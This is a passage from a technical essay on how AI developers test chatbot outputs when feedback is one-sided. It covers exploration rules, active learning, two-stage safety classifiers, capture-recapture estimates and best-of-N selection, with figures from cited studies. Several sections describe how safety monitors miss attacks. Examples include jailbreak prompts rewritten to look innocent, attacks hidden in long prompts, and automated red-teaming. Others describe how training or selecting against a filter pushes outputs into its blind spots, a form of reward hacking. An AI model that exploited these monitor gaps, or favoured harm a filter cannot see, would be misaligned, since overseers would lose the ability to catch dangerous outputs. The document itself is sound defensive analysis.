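Random exploration can be slow. Suppose the developer spends 100 of the 2,000 weekly reviews on random rejected outputs. Only 500 of the 98,000 rejected outputs are about medicine, so reviewers read one of them every two weeks on average. If dangerous outputs turn up at the true rate, the developer needs about 20 more tests to bring the estimate from zero back up to 5%, which takes around 39 weeks. Nearly 2,000 dangerous outputs would go unread in that time. Doubling the number of random reviews would halve the wait but use another 100 reviews a week.

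### The apple-tasting rule

A fixed exploration share doesn't shrink, even after years of clean results. The best-known alternative adjusts the amount of exploration to the filter's record. It comes from a problem that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* and later treated at length in *Apple tasting* (2000). A learner inspects apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals whether an apple was good. In AI testing, the good apple corresponds to a dangerous output, because that is the kind worth testing.

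When the learner would reject a case, their rule tests it anyway with probability √((m + 1)/t), where m is the number of mistakes and t the number of cases tested so far. With no mistakes, the probability is 10% after 100 tests and 1% after 10,000. If exploration has found eight mistakes by then, it is 3%. Exploration thus declines gradually while no mistakes are found and increases each time one is.

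A developer would have to count only the misses that exploration has uncovered in m, because if m included false alarms, the 1,920 safe outputs among the first 2,000 tests would push the probability to about 98%. The developer would also have to adapt the rule to the review budget, which the rule doesn't account for. After one week with no known misses, it gives a probability of 2.2%, which means about 2,200 extra reviews across 98,000 rejected outputs, more than the weekly budget. After 104,000 tests, the probability is 0.3%, or about 300 reviews a week, which fits within the budget.

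Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, used the apple-tasting rule in a system that closely resembles a triage loop. The system was designed to label the words in a text, for instance as names of people or organisations, with as little expert help as possible. A simple heuristic proposes each label, and a learned classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree. The system asks the expert only if the classifier predicts disagreement or the rule overrides its prediction. If the classifier wrongly predicts agreement, the error goes unnoticed and a wrong label enters the training data, whereas wrongly predicting disagreement only leads to an unnecessary question.

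On three labelling tasks, the system needed significantly fewer expert labels than a method that always asked, with similar or better accuracy, and apple tasting contributed to the result. The expert was simulated from existing labels. Two of Brantley and colleagues' changes would probably also suit AI testing. They kept a separate count for each of the heuristic's labels, which for a chatbot could mean one count per kind of output. They also had to shift the rule towards asking more often when one label was far more common than the others, as "safe" is in AI testing.

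### A bonus for uncertainty

Both of these rules choose exploratory cases at random, whether the filter has seen thousands of similar cases or none. Jiang and colleagues instead give each case a bonus that depends on how little the model knows about it. Their algorithm accepts a case if

μ(xᵀβₜ) − c + ρₜ√(xᵀA⁻¹x) > 0

Here βₜ is the current estimate of the weights. The matrix A is the sum of xxᵀ over all cases accepted so far, so it records which combinations of features the model has labels for. The square root is large if x points in a direction that few accepted cases share. ρₜ scales the bonus and grows very slowly with time.

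If every kind of output is orthogonal to the others, the square root is 1/√n, where n is the number of tests of that kind. With ρ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, 20 safe verdicts on the medicine outputs give an estimate of zero and a bonus of 0.5/√20, or 11%. Testing continues because the bonus is above the 5% threshold. The filter would drop the kind only after 100 safe verdicts in a row. If the true danger rate is 10%, the chance of such a run is about 1 in 38,000, compared with 12% for the run of 20 that ended testing without the bonus. The drawback is that a harmless kind also gets 100 tests before the filter drops it.

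Jiang and colleagues proved that the total loss of their bonus rule over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. They compared it with a passive learner, which accepts everything for an initial period and then fits its model once. By their bound, the passive learner's total loss grows as T to the power 2/3. To halve the average loss, the bonus rule needs about four times as many rounds and the passive learner about eight times as many. The passive learner's guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, whereas the bonus rule's guarantee holds for any sequence of cases if the model of the outcomes is right.

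They tested the algorithm on ten public datasets, including bank marketing, credit and criminal reoffending, with two cutoffs for each. With linear regression, it had a lower loss than the greedy learner in all 20 comparisons. On data about customers leaving a company, its loss was 14.9, compared with 47.0 for the greedy learner. With logistic regression, it did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and made practically no difference on the bank data. A simpler rule that gives every case the same shrinking bonus achieved much of the gain, with a loss of 18.8 on the customer data.

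These figures probably overstate the benefit of exploration. The researchers tuned its strength for each method and dataset, which requires outcomes that a developer would not have. Their cutoffs also put 30% or 50% of the cases on the accepted side, compared with 2% in the running example. Their theory covers models with a fixed list of features, and they leave neural networks to future work. This kind of bonus also works only if the features show that a case is unusual. A dangerous recipe gets almost no bonus if its features are almost the same as those of hundreds of harmless recipes that reviewers have already read.

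### What later apple-tasting results add

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) restates a guarantee that the original work on apple tasting gave for its approach. If a learner would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses when it sees every label, then the version converted to one-sided feedback makes on average at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes in T rounds.

This guarantee is weak at the scale of a chatbot. The chatbot in the running example produces 5.2 million outputs a year, of which 6,240 are dangerous. Even if the learner would make only two misses with full feedback, the bound allows about 6,450 mistakes, which is more than the 6,240 a filter would make if it never tested anything. The bound covers the worst case, and a real filter may do far better, but a developer could not use the bound as evidence of safety.

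Raman and colleagues also worked out the fewest expected mistakes any learner can achieve. If some rule in the set the learner considers is always right, this minimum stays constant, grows as √T or grows as T, depending on the set. A rough argument shows where √T comes from. Suppose exactly one item in an endless list is dangerous, and the learner must handle a million arrivals (T). If it tests unfamiliar items with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it wastes about 1,000 tests. If the dangerous item keeps arriving, about 1,000 copies get past before a test catches one. Testing more often lets fewer copies past but wastes more tests, and the two numbers balance at a probability of 1 in 1,000, or one in √T.

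Expert verdicts are sometimes wrong, as the disagreement between OpenAI's clinicians showed. Raman and colleagues proved that even with noisy labels, the number of extra mistakes a learner makes compared with the best available rule grows only slightly faster than √T, provided the set of rules has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension measures how many mistakes a hostile sequence of cases can force on a learner that sees every label. The proof settled a question that Helmbold and colleagues had left open.

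Almost all of these methods rely on random choices. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, gave the first widely applicable deterministic learner. They showed that, if the labels contain no noise, such a learner can succeed wherever a randomised one can, with a mistake bound of order √(L·T·log T), where L is the Littlestone dimension. A deterministic rule is easier to reproduce and check, but it has a serious drawback for AI testing because it breaks overlap, just as a fixed threshold does. The learner may still find its blind spots, but the developer can't weight the tested cases to estimate how common danger is.

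The theory so far assumes that cases arrive one at a time in an order that someone else controls. A developer who has collected a week of outputs can test them in any order. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, analyse a learner that sees the whole pool and picks the order itself, like a company choosing which job applicants to interview. Suppose every output above some unknown score is dangerous and every output below it is safe. If an adversary controls the order, the learner's mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of cases, but if the learner works down from the highest score, it makes only one mistake, on the first safe output, and can then stop.

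A triage loop already tests from the highest score down. This would be nearly perfect under a stricter version of the assumption that danger falls as the score falls, but a new kind of failure breaks both versions in the same way. When no rule fits the verdicts perfectly, Devale and colleagues find that mistakes beyond those of the best rule grow at least about as fast as the square root of the pool's size, even when the learner chooses the order of testing.

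### When greedy selection wins

There is evidence against exploring much. Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, studied settings such as email filters whose users never open messages marked as spam. He found that apple tasting could use more labels than it needed to perform well, and that active learning methods, which choose cases for their value in training the model, needed fewer. Jiang and colleagues summarise his result more bluntly, saying that apple tasting was less effective than a simple greedy strategy.

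Sculley also found that one-sided feedback can severely degrade one greedy learner, the Perceptron, an early algorithm that updates its model only when it makes a mistake. The likely reason is that every visible error in a triage loop is a false alarm, so each update makes the filter less likely to flag anything. If a learner also updates on the dangerous cases it correctly flagged, those updates push in the opposite direction.

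Greedy selection should do well if the filter accepts a large share of cases, what it learns from them applies to the rest, and the mix of cases changes enough to bring rejected kinds of cases back above the threshold by chance. Email probably meets these conditions better than AI testing. A spam filter gets feedback on everything it delivers, usually many messages a day, and both spam and ordinary mail are common. In the running example, the filter accepts only 2% of outputs, and barely one output in a thousand is dangerous.

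Tax audits fall somewhere in between. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS wants its audits to recover unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much goes unpaid across the population. It runs two audit programmes. One audits about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within groups of taxpayers, and the other targets returns that look risky.

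The IRS trains its risk model only on the random audits, which avoids the feedback loop. A developer could train its filter only on randomly chosen outputs, but would learn much less from them. About 47% of randomly chosen returns in the study led to an adjustment of at least $200, whereas 15,000 random outputs from the running example would contain about 18 dangerous ones.

Henderson and colleagues simulated a combined programme using data from the random audits of 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the full population. Each year an algorithm could audit 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, and the results arrived a year later. The first two years' selections were entirely random.

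| Selection rule | Unpaid tax found | Bias of population estimate | Spread of population estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Uncertainty bonus | $42.4M | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Greedy plus a 10% random share | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Fully random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

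Greedy selection found the most money, although its lead over the other targeted rules was within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that it explored by accident, because its predictions were imprecise and the pool of taxpayers changed from year to year. They warn that accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

But its estimate for the whole population was poor, with a bias of 16.4%. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias to 6.1% and reduced revenue by about 5%. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, favours risky returns but gives every return a known chance of selection, which allows a theoretically unbiased estimate.

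Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because public agencies often have to produce unbiased figures. But the typical error of a single estimate, combining bias and spread, is roughly 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for greedy selection and 10% for greedy selection with a random share. A developer who needs one usable figure this month might reasonably choose the last of these. Over many months, though, averaging reduces the spread but not the bias.

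The uncertainty bonus did no better than greedy selection in this study. It selected more high-income taxpayers for audit without recovering more money, apparently because large incomes are hard to predict. The bonus did not distinguish between cases where the model was uncertain because it had seen too few similar returns and cases where it was uncertain because outcomes vary a lot. A chatbot's filter could have the same problem with outputs on which experts disagree. It would keep selecting them for testing, even though more verdicts would not settle the disagreement.

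### What exploration costs

Much of the research on one-sided feedback assumes that a wrong acceptance does damage. To learn about applicants it would normally refuse, a bank has to lend them money, and some will default. Rateike and colleagues set a university's payoff at 1 − c for admitting a student who does well, −c for admitting one who doesn't, and zero for a rejection, where c is the cost of a place. An unnecessary tax audit costs the agency money and burdens someone who did nothing wrong.

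When an expert reviews a chatbot output that turns out to be safe, the only loss is the cost of the review, because the output already exists and reading it does no harm. The review costs the same whatever the verdict, and that cost is small compared with the harm some misses could do. In apple tasting, by contrast, a wasted test and a miss count as equally bad. An AI developer therefore has reason to explore more than a bank would, and more than it would under a rule that weighs the two mistakes equally.

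Exploration still takes reviews away from other outputs, because the review budget is limited. Suppose 1% of the outputs just above the threshold are dangerous. If the developer moves 100 weekly reviews from there to random rejected outputs, reviewers will find about one fewer dangerous output a week. With 40 misses among 98,000 rejected outputs, they will find a miss about once every 25 weeks. Exploration is therefore a poor way to stop individual harms, since reviewers give up around 25 dangerous outputs for each miss they find. It makes sense only if a discovered miss is worth far more than an ordinary find, for instance because it exposes a kind of failure that the filter has rejected hundreds of times.

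The comparison with lending is closer when the filter is judging a scenario that nobody has run yet. Running the scenario means letting a model act, and in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations some of the models' actions reached the systems of real organisations. The developer may also use weaker containment for a scenario that the filter wrongly expects to be safe. Exploratory agent runs should therefore have the same isolation as runs that the filter flags as dangerous, which makes them more expensive than reading a transcript.

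## Active learning and cheap first-stage screening

Active learning can reduce the number of tests needed for exploration by picking the cases whose labels should improve the filter most. In Sculley's spam research, active learning methods needed fewer labels than apple tasting. But most of these methods concentrate on cases where the filter is uncertain, so they tend to skip the worst misses in AI testing, which are cases where the filter is confident and wrong.

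### Uncertainty, high scores and diversity

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the main selection rules and how they used some of them to build OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects content such as hate speech, violence and self-harm.

Uncertainty sampling picks the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. The simplest version takes scores closest to 0.5. Another trains several models and picks the cases where their predictions differ. Diversity sampling spreads labels across different kinds of cases, for instance by clustering the unlabelled cases and labelling some from each cluster. High-score sampling picks the cases scored as most likely to be undesired, as a triage loop already does, and gives the model examples that would be rare in a random sample.

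When dangerous outputs are rare, uncertainty sampling and high-score sampling select nearly the same cases. If the filter in the running example is well calibrated, its scores across all 100,000 outputs add up to about 120, the number of dangerous ones. At most 240 outputs can score 0.5 or higher, and at most 2,000 can score 0.06 or higher. Any output whose score leaves serious doubt about whether it is dangerous is therefore already in the top 2,000, which reviewers would read anyway. Switching to uncertainty sampling would leave the rejected region almost as unexplored as before.

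### OpenAI's moderation experiment

OpenAI's team first drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored the texts with the latest version of the classifier. Three procedures then ran in parallel to choose texts for annotators to label. The first picked at random, the second picked at random among texts that scored above a threshold, and the third picked texts with scores closest to 0.5. The team pooled the selected texts and adjusted the mix to make it more varied. They changed each procedure's share over time, depending on which categories they most wanted to improve.

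To test whether the combined procedure was worth the effort, Markov and colleagues trained the classifier twice, starting both times from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production texts, chose about 2,000 for labelling and retrained. They chose texts with the combined procedure in one run and purely at random in the other.

About 40% of the texts chosen by the combined procedure contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. That is roughly 800 examples per round instead of 68. The difference mattered most for rare categories. Hateful content that included threats or calls for violence made up 0.03% of the random texts, so a random round would usually contain one example or none. The combined procedure raised the share to 0.67%, or about 13 examples.

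The classifier trained on the combined selection also improved more in every category, by up to ten times in rare ones. This second result is harder to interpret because the team measured it on about 5,500 production texts. If those were drawn at random, only one or two would contain hateful threats. The experiment is also several years old, and OpenAI's current classifiers may work differently.

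Like the 4% in the running example, the 40% figure is not an estimate of prevalence. Only the random part could provide one. Markov and colleagues kept that part so that some of their data would stay consistent with production traffic, and it was also the only part that gave low-scoring texts a chance of being labelled. (A developer who records each case's inclusion probability can correct estimates from the other parts as well.)

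Selection bias still entered through the team's quality checks on the annotators' work. For each category, internal auditors re-read ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The second group was supposed to show how much the annotators missed. An undesired text that both the annotator and the classifier missed could not appear in either group, so the audit would tend to overstate the annotators' recall.

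### The missed cluster

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of tests needed when its assumptions hold. Suppose a single number from 0 to 1,000 describes each output, outputs are spread evenly along that range, and everything above an unknown cutoff of 700 is dangerous. A learner tests an output at 500, finds it safe and concludes that the cutoff is higher. It then tests 750, which is dangerous, and 625, which is safe. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests locate the cutoff to within about one unit. Testing randomly chosen outputs would take roughly a thousand tests to reach the same precision.

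Now suppose outputs between 100 and 110 are also dangerous. The learner's first test, at 500, found a safe output, so it never tests anything below 500. After ten tests it has an almost perfect estimate of the cutoff but still misclassifies 1% of all outputs. Further tests near 700 will not correct this, but a thousand random tests would almost certainly include some outputs between 100 and 110.

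The learner in this example fails because it assumes a single cutoff. A neural network could represent the second dangerous region, but it would need a verdict from that region to learn that it exists. Until then, it may give those outputs a score near zero, and a rule that selects scores near 0.5 will skip them. Training several networks and looking for disagreement may not help either, because they all learn from the same verdicts and may make the same mistake.

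Diversity sampling protects better, as long as the clustering separates dangerous cases from safe ones. It would find a new kind of failure that uses unusual vocabulary. But the dangerous dosing advice inside cheerful recipes would probably end up in a large cluster of harmless recipes, and a few tests from that cluster could easily miss it. Markov and colleagues did not try diversity sampling in their experiment because it required too much computation.

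### Automated red-teaming has the same problem

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. In automated red-teaming, a developer trains one language model to write prompts that make another behave badly. A classifier scores each response, and the attacking model receives a reward when the score indicates harm. The attacking model generates new cases instead of choosing among existing ones, but a learned score again guides the search.

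*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers trained this way tend to settle on a few easy kinds of failure. Once one kind of prompt earns a high reward, training does little to push the attacker toward other kinds. Earlier researchers added a reward for novelty or trained the attacker to sample from many kinds of successful prompt, but Yun and colleagues found these attackers still produced variations within a few easy categories.

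To remove the easy rewards, they periodically trained the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, then reset the attacker and started again. The old prompts no longer earned a reward, so the attacker had to look for other weaknesses. The extra training took only 6% more computation.

They then compared how well the collected prompts worked as safety training data. Across four small open models, versions trained on prompts from the new method resisted 99.7% of attacks on average, compared with 91.0% for the best earlier method and 39.6% without such training. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on prompts from the best earlier method, while the earlier attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on prompts from the new one.

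A developer might apply the idea to a triage loop by setting aside outputs that closely resemble confirmed failures, which would free reviewers for less familiar ones. But the search would still be limited to failures that the score can detect. In the red-teaming experiments, the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, supplied the reward and decided whether an attack had succeeded, so harm it missed earned no reward and did not count against the target. A classifier can also flag harmless outputs. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) found that their search sometimes triggered the classifier's mistakes instead of real harm, so they used a separate classifier to evaluate the results.

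### Why the first stage limits recall

Developers use two-stage screening on live traffic. The first stage takes little compute, and the second checks only what the first passes on. The second stage may be a larger model, a human reviewer, or both in turn.

Let A = 1 if the first stage passes a case on, and B = 1 if the second stage then flags it. The system catches a dangerous case only if both happen, so its recall is

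P(A = 1 | Y = 1) × P(B = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Overall recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the fraction the second stage flags of the dangerous cases it receives. That fraction can't be more than 1, so overall recall can't exceed the first stage's recall, however good the second stage is.

Suppose a first stage passes on 10,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the running example, including 108 of the 120 dangerous ones, so its recall is 90%. If the second stage catches 95% of the dangerous outputs it receives, overall recall is 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%. A developer who evaluates the second stage only on the outputs it receives will measure 95% recall, which is higher than the recall of the whole system.

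A study of software security illustrates how a filter's recall can differ from the recall of the whole process. In *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis*, Ni, Sabino and colleagues (2026) started with 33,011 JavaScript packages. An existing analysis tool flagged possible vulnerabilities in 2,051 of them, and the researchers trained models to decide which reports were real. At one setting, their best model found 99.2% of the exploitable cases among the tool's reports. If the tool had missed half of the exploitable packages, the recall of the whole process would be just under 50%, but the model's recall on the tool's reports would still be 99.2%.

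The loss can be severe for failures that were absent from the first stage's training data. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tests this on web traffic. The first stage passes the 20% of traffic that it ranks highest to the second stage, Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. The table gives the share of attacks that the whole system caught, for one type of attack that was absent from the learned first stages' training data.

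| First stage | Share caught |
|---|---|
| None: Jev reads everything | 99% |
| Simple model based on short sequences of text | 19% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| Rules that score how unusual a request is | 97% |

Passing on a random 20% of this traffic would have caught about 20% of these attacks, so the simple text model did no better than chance against them. The rules did well because they were not learned from attacks and so were not tuned to particular ones. But the system with the rules caught only 29% of another type of attack, most of which the rules scored zero, the same as ordinary traffic. These results are for web requests and come mostly from a single training run. The percentages won't carry over to chatbot outputs, but choosing a first stage by its performance on known failures is probably risky there too.

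### Anthropic's and Google's systems

Anthropic uses two-stage screening to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two versions. In the first, a small language model read every exchange between a user and the protected model, and passed about 10% to a model roughly three times as large. This reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with using one large classifier for every exchange, although much of the reduction came from an updated classifier and other engineering improvements.

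In the later version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal and used about 40 times less computation than the single large classifier.

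Cunningham and colleagues could not measure the system's recall from that month of traffic without labels for a sample of the exchanges that the probe did not pass on, so they relied on red-teaming instead. For the earlier version, they set the first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from past red-teaming, which ensured high recall on attacks the company already knew about. To look for unknown attacks, they paid people to try to break each system.

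Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the later version over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts. The rate for the oldest system in the comparison was 0.019. The drop is encouraging, but the new rate rests on a single discovery. Even assuming the attempts were independent, a standard 95% interval reaches 0.028 per thousand, above the old system's rate. The rate also reflects only the people who took part. Nobody in the paid programme for the earlier two-stage version found a method that got it to answer all the target questions in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme later found methods that worked on most questions, using considerable effort and automated tools.

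Red-teaming has an advantage over a triage loop's own verdicts because it can reveal the filter's misses. Red-teamers search for cases that the filter gets wrong, and an independent grader decides whether the response was harmful. But red-teaming can't measure the filter's recall on ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how often ordinary users do what the red-teamers did.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a Google DeepMind system that screens prompts sent to Gemini for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt. Prompts that score below a lower threshold count as harmless, those above an upper threshold count as attacks, and only those in between go to a larger language model. This combination had a lower test error than the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The larger model can correct the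 probe's mistakes on the prompts in between, but it never receives an attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold.

On several kinds of labelled test set, the probe the team selected, used alone, missed 2.4% of attacks based on published jailbreaks (known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent. Its recall in practice therefore depends on the mix of attacks people send, which nobody knows. The team also chose a threshold that favoured ordinary users, giving a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times the weight of a miss.

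A simpler probe in the same study failed in a way that matches the missed-cluster problem. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The probe the team selected also trained on short prompts but combined the text differently, and it missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. The researchers could see the problem because they had deliberately built a labelled set of long attacks.

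The second stage can miss more cases than the first. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev to screen 970 test prompts for a small chatbot. Low-scoring prompts went straight to the chatbot and high-scoring ones were blocked. For the 8.1% that needed a second check, Jev also judged the chatbot's answer, without seeing the prompt. Of the 720 prompts labelled harmful, 40 received an answer. By the study's counts, 11 of these answers skipped the second check and the other 29 passed it. Some of the 29 were probably harmless, since a harmful prompt does not always lead to a harmful answer. Even a perfect second check would not have caught the 11 that skipped it.

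### Can a second filter check the first?

A developer can look for dangerous cases that the filter missed by running a different filter over the rejected cases and having an expert check whether the ones it flags are dangerous. More ambitiously, the developer could use the overlap between the two filters to estimate how many dangerous cases both missed.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake with a similar method, called capture–recapture. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 they catch have marks, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 500. This works only if marked fish are as likely as unmarked ones to be caught the second time.

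For two filters, let a be the number of dangerous cases that both catch, b the number that only the first catches, c the number that only the second catches and d the number that both miss. If the filters' errors are independent, the second catches the same proportion of the cases that the first caught as of those that it missed. Then a/b = c/d, so

d = bc/a

The developer can observe a, b and c if experts check everything that either filter flags. The formula then estimates d using only what the filters catch.

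In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide figures for testing this. They work at KT, a South Korean telecoms company, and at Sungkyunkwan and Kyungpook National universities, and list no affiliation with TypeSafe, Jev's maker. They ran Jev on chatbot responses that people had already labelled, 267 of them as harmful. Jev passed 30 of the harmful responses as safe with high confidence. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, passed 29 this way when set to send the same share of all responses to a stronger judge as Jev did. In the table, "caught" means that a filter either flagged the response or sent it on because its confidence was low.

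| | Llama Guard 3 caught it | Llama Guard 3 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Jev caught it | 223 | 14 |
| Jev missed it | 15 | 15 |

If the errors were independent, both filters would miss about 30 × 29/267, or 3, of the same harmful responses. They both missed 15. Capture–recapture gives an even lower estimate, 14 × 15/223, or about 0.9, because it can use only the three cells in which at least one filter caught the response. A developer without the human labels would conclude that roughly one harmful response had escaped both filters.

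The comparison with a third filter, WildGuard, gives almost the same result. WildGuard missed 33 of the harmful responses and shared 16 of those misses with Jev, while the formula predicts 1.1 shared misses.

Two filters tend to miss the same cases when some cases are hard for every filter. The responses that both catch are then mostly easy ones, which makes both filters look more thorough than they are on the harder cases, so the formula's estimate is too low. The size of the shortfall depends on how strongly the filters' errors are related, which the developer can't learn from a, b and c.

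Some of the shared misses may be labelling errors. If a harmless response is mislabelled "harmful", two filters that correctly pass it appear to share a miss. Such errors are plausible because, in a separate part of the study, two people labelled 200 responses and agreed only slightly more often than chance. But even if 10 of the 15 shared misses were harmless responses, the remaining 5 would still be about five times the estimate.

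A stronger model does not necessarily solve the problem. Of the 200 responses, Jev confidently passed 10 that the final human label called harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. The two annotators never both called any of the 10 harmful, so the models may have been right about some of them. The other models were much more useful where Jev was unsure. GPT-4o mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses in that group, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8. However, a system that forwards only uncertain cases will not send these models the harmful responses that Jev confidently passes.

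When Lee and colleagues raised the confidence required to accept Jev's verdict from 93% to 99%, the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently missed fell from 11.2% to 1.9%. But the share of all responses sent to the stronger judge rose from 19% to 63%, which eliminates much of the saving.

Adding a second filter is still worthwhile, because Llama Guard 3 caught half of the responses that Jev missed. A second filter should help most when it relies on different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared text classifiers with their probe, which reads a model's internal activity. Two text classifiers' scores were more closely related to each other than the probe's scores were to a text classifier's. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. Even so, both filters can miss the same case, and the developer then has no evidence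 of it.

### Picking the best of many candidates

When a filter chooses outputs for testing, the reviewer finds out which ones it wrongly flagged as dangerous. Developers can also use a filter to choose which outputs to keep, for instance by generating many replies and sending the user the one it scores as safest. Overestimating danger then does little harm, but a dangerous reply that the filter scores as safe can go straight to the user.

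Training a chatbot against a filter creates similar pressure. Lee and colleagues trained a small chatbot with Jev's probability that a response was safe as the reward. In their main run, the share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful and confidently passed by Jev fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so a larger proportion of the remaining harm was in its blind spot. When they rounded the reward to zero or one, the share of responses that were harmful and confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in another. Both of these chatbots still improved on a standard test of resistance to harmful requests. The harm estimates came from another classifier, and the human labels suggest that it greatly overstated the level of harm.

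Selection can have this effect even without training. Suppose that 2% of candidate replies are dangerous but look safe to the filter. If those replies are otherwise ordinary, the highest-scoring candidate has a 2% chance of being one of them, however many candidates there are. But suppose they also score higher than all the others, perhaps because a reply that ignores a safety rule can be more directly helpful. Then the chance of picking a dangerous reply is about 10% with 5 candidates and 78% with 75.

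*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder form of this in simulated robots. A robot's control model proposed several movements, and a verifier predicted what each would do and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately made the verifier imperfect, for instance by adding random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In one test, they rejected every movement the verifier flagged as unsafe and chose the one with the most predicted progress from the rest, so any unsafe choice was one the verifier had missed. At the same set of decision points, unsafe choices rose from 95 when the model proposed 5 movements to 161 when it proposed 75.

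Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 slightly reduced the share of attempts with a safety violation, from 10.3% to 9.1%. A perfect verifier would have reduced it to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the possible benefit. The errors did more damage in some tasks. For example, in one group that involved avoiding harm to people, the violation rate rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, though the researchers highlighted this group because the effect was strong there.

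Choosing at random among the high-scoring movements, with better-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped somewhat. With 75 candidates, it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for one kind of error and from 9.5% to 7.2% for another. Changing the relative weight of safety and progress improved results in some settings and worsened them in others.

These experiments used simulated robots and errors that the researchers added themselves, so we can't use them to predict how often a chatbot's filter would choose a dangerous reply. They do suggest that a developer who picks the best of 75 replies should have experts test a random sample of the selected replies, because the filter's miss rate may be much higher among those than among ordinary candidates.

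## Random checks of the rejected cases

Running the costly test on a random sample of rejected cases helps train the filter and can also show how many dangerous cases the filter may be missing, without any assumption about the filter's scores. In the running example, the verdicts on tested outputs showed only that prevalence was at most 98.08%. If 1,000 random checks of rejected outputs all come back safe, that upper bound falls to about 0.37%.

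### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the rejected outputs is dangerous. One randomly chosen output is safe with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n safe verdicts, the developer can work out how large p could be before such a clean result became implausible. The usual cut-off for "implausible" is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

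p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Even with only 30 tests, it gives 10%, close to the exact answer of 9.5%. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. This also applies to AI testing, because the bound will be too low if the costly test misses danger.

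The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that nobody saw in a drug's trials. This can make them look more common than they are.

### A thousand clean checks

If 1,000 random checks find no dangerous outputs, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the danger rate in the rejected region, or 294 misses among 98,000 outputs. The running example has 40 misses, and 1,000 checks would find none of them about two times in three. The developer will therefore probably get a clean result from a filter that misses a third of all dangerous outputs. There is also a 27% chance that the checks find exactly one miss, which scales up to an estimate of 98, more than twice the true number.

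The table shows what larger and smaller clean samples would establish. The last column gives the chance of a clean result if there are 40 misses.

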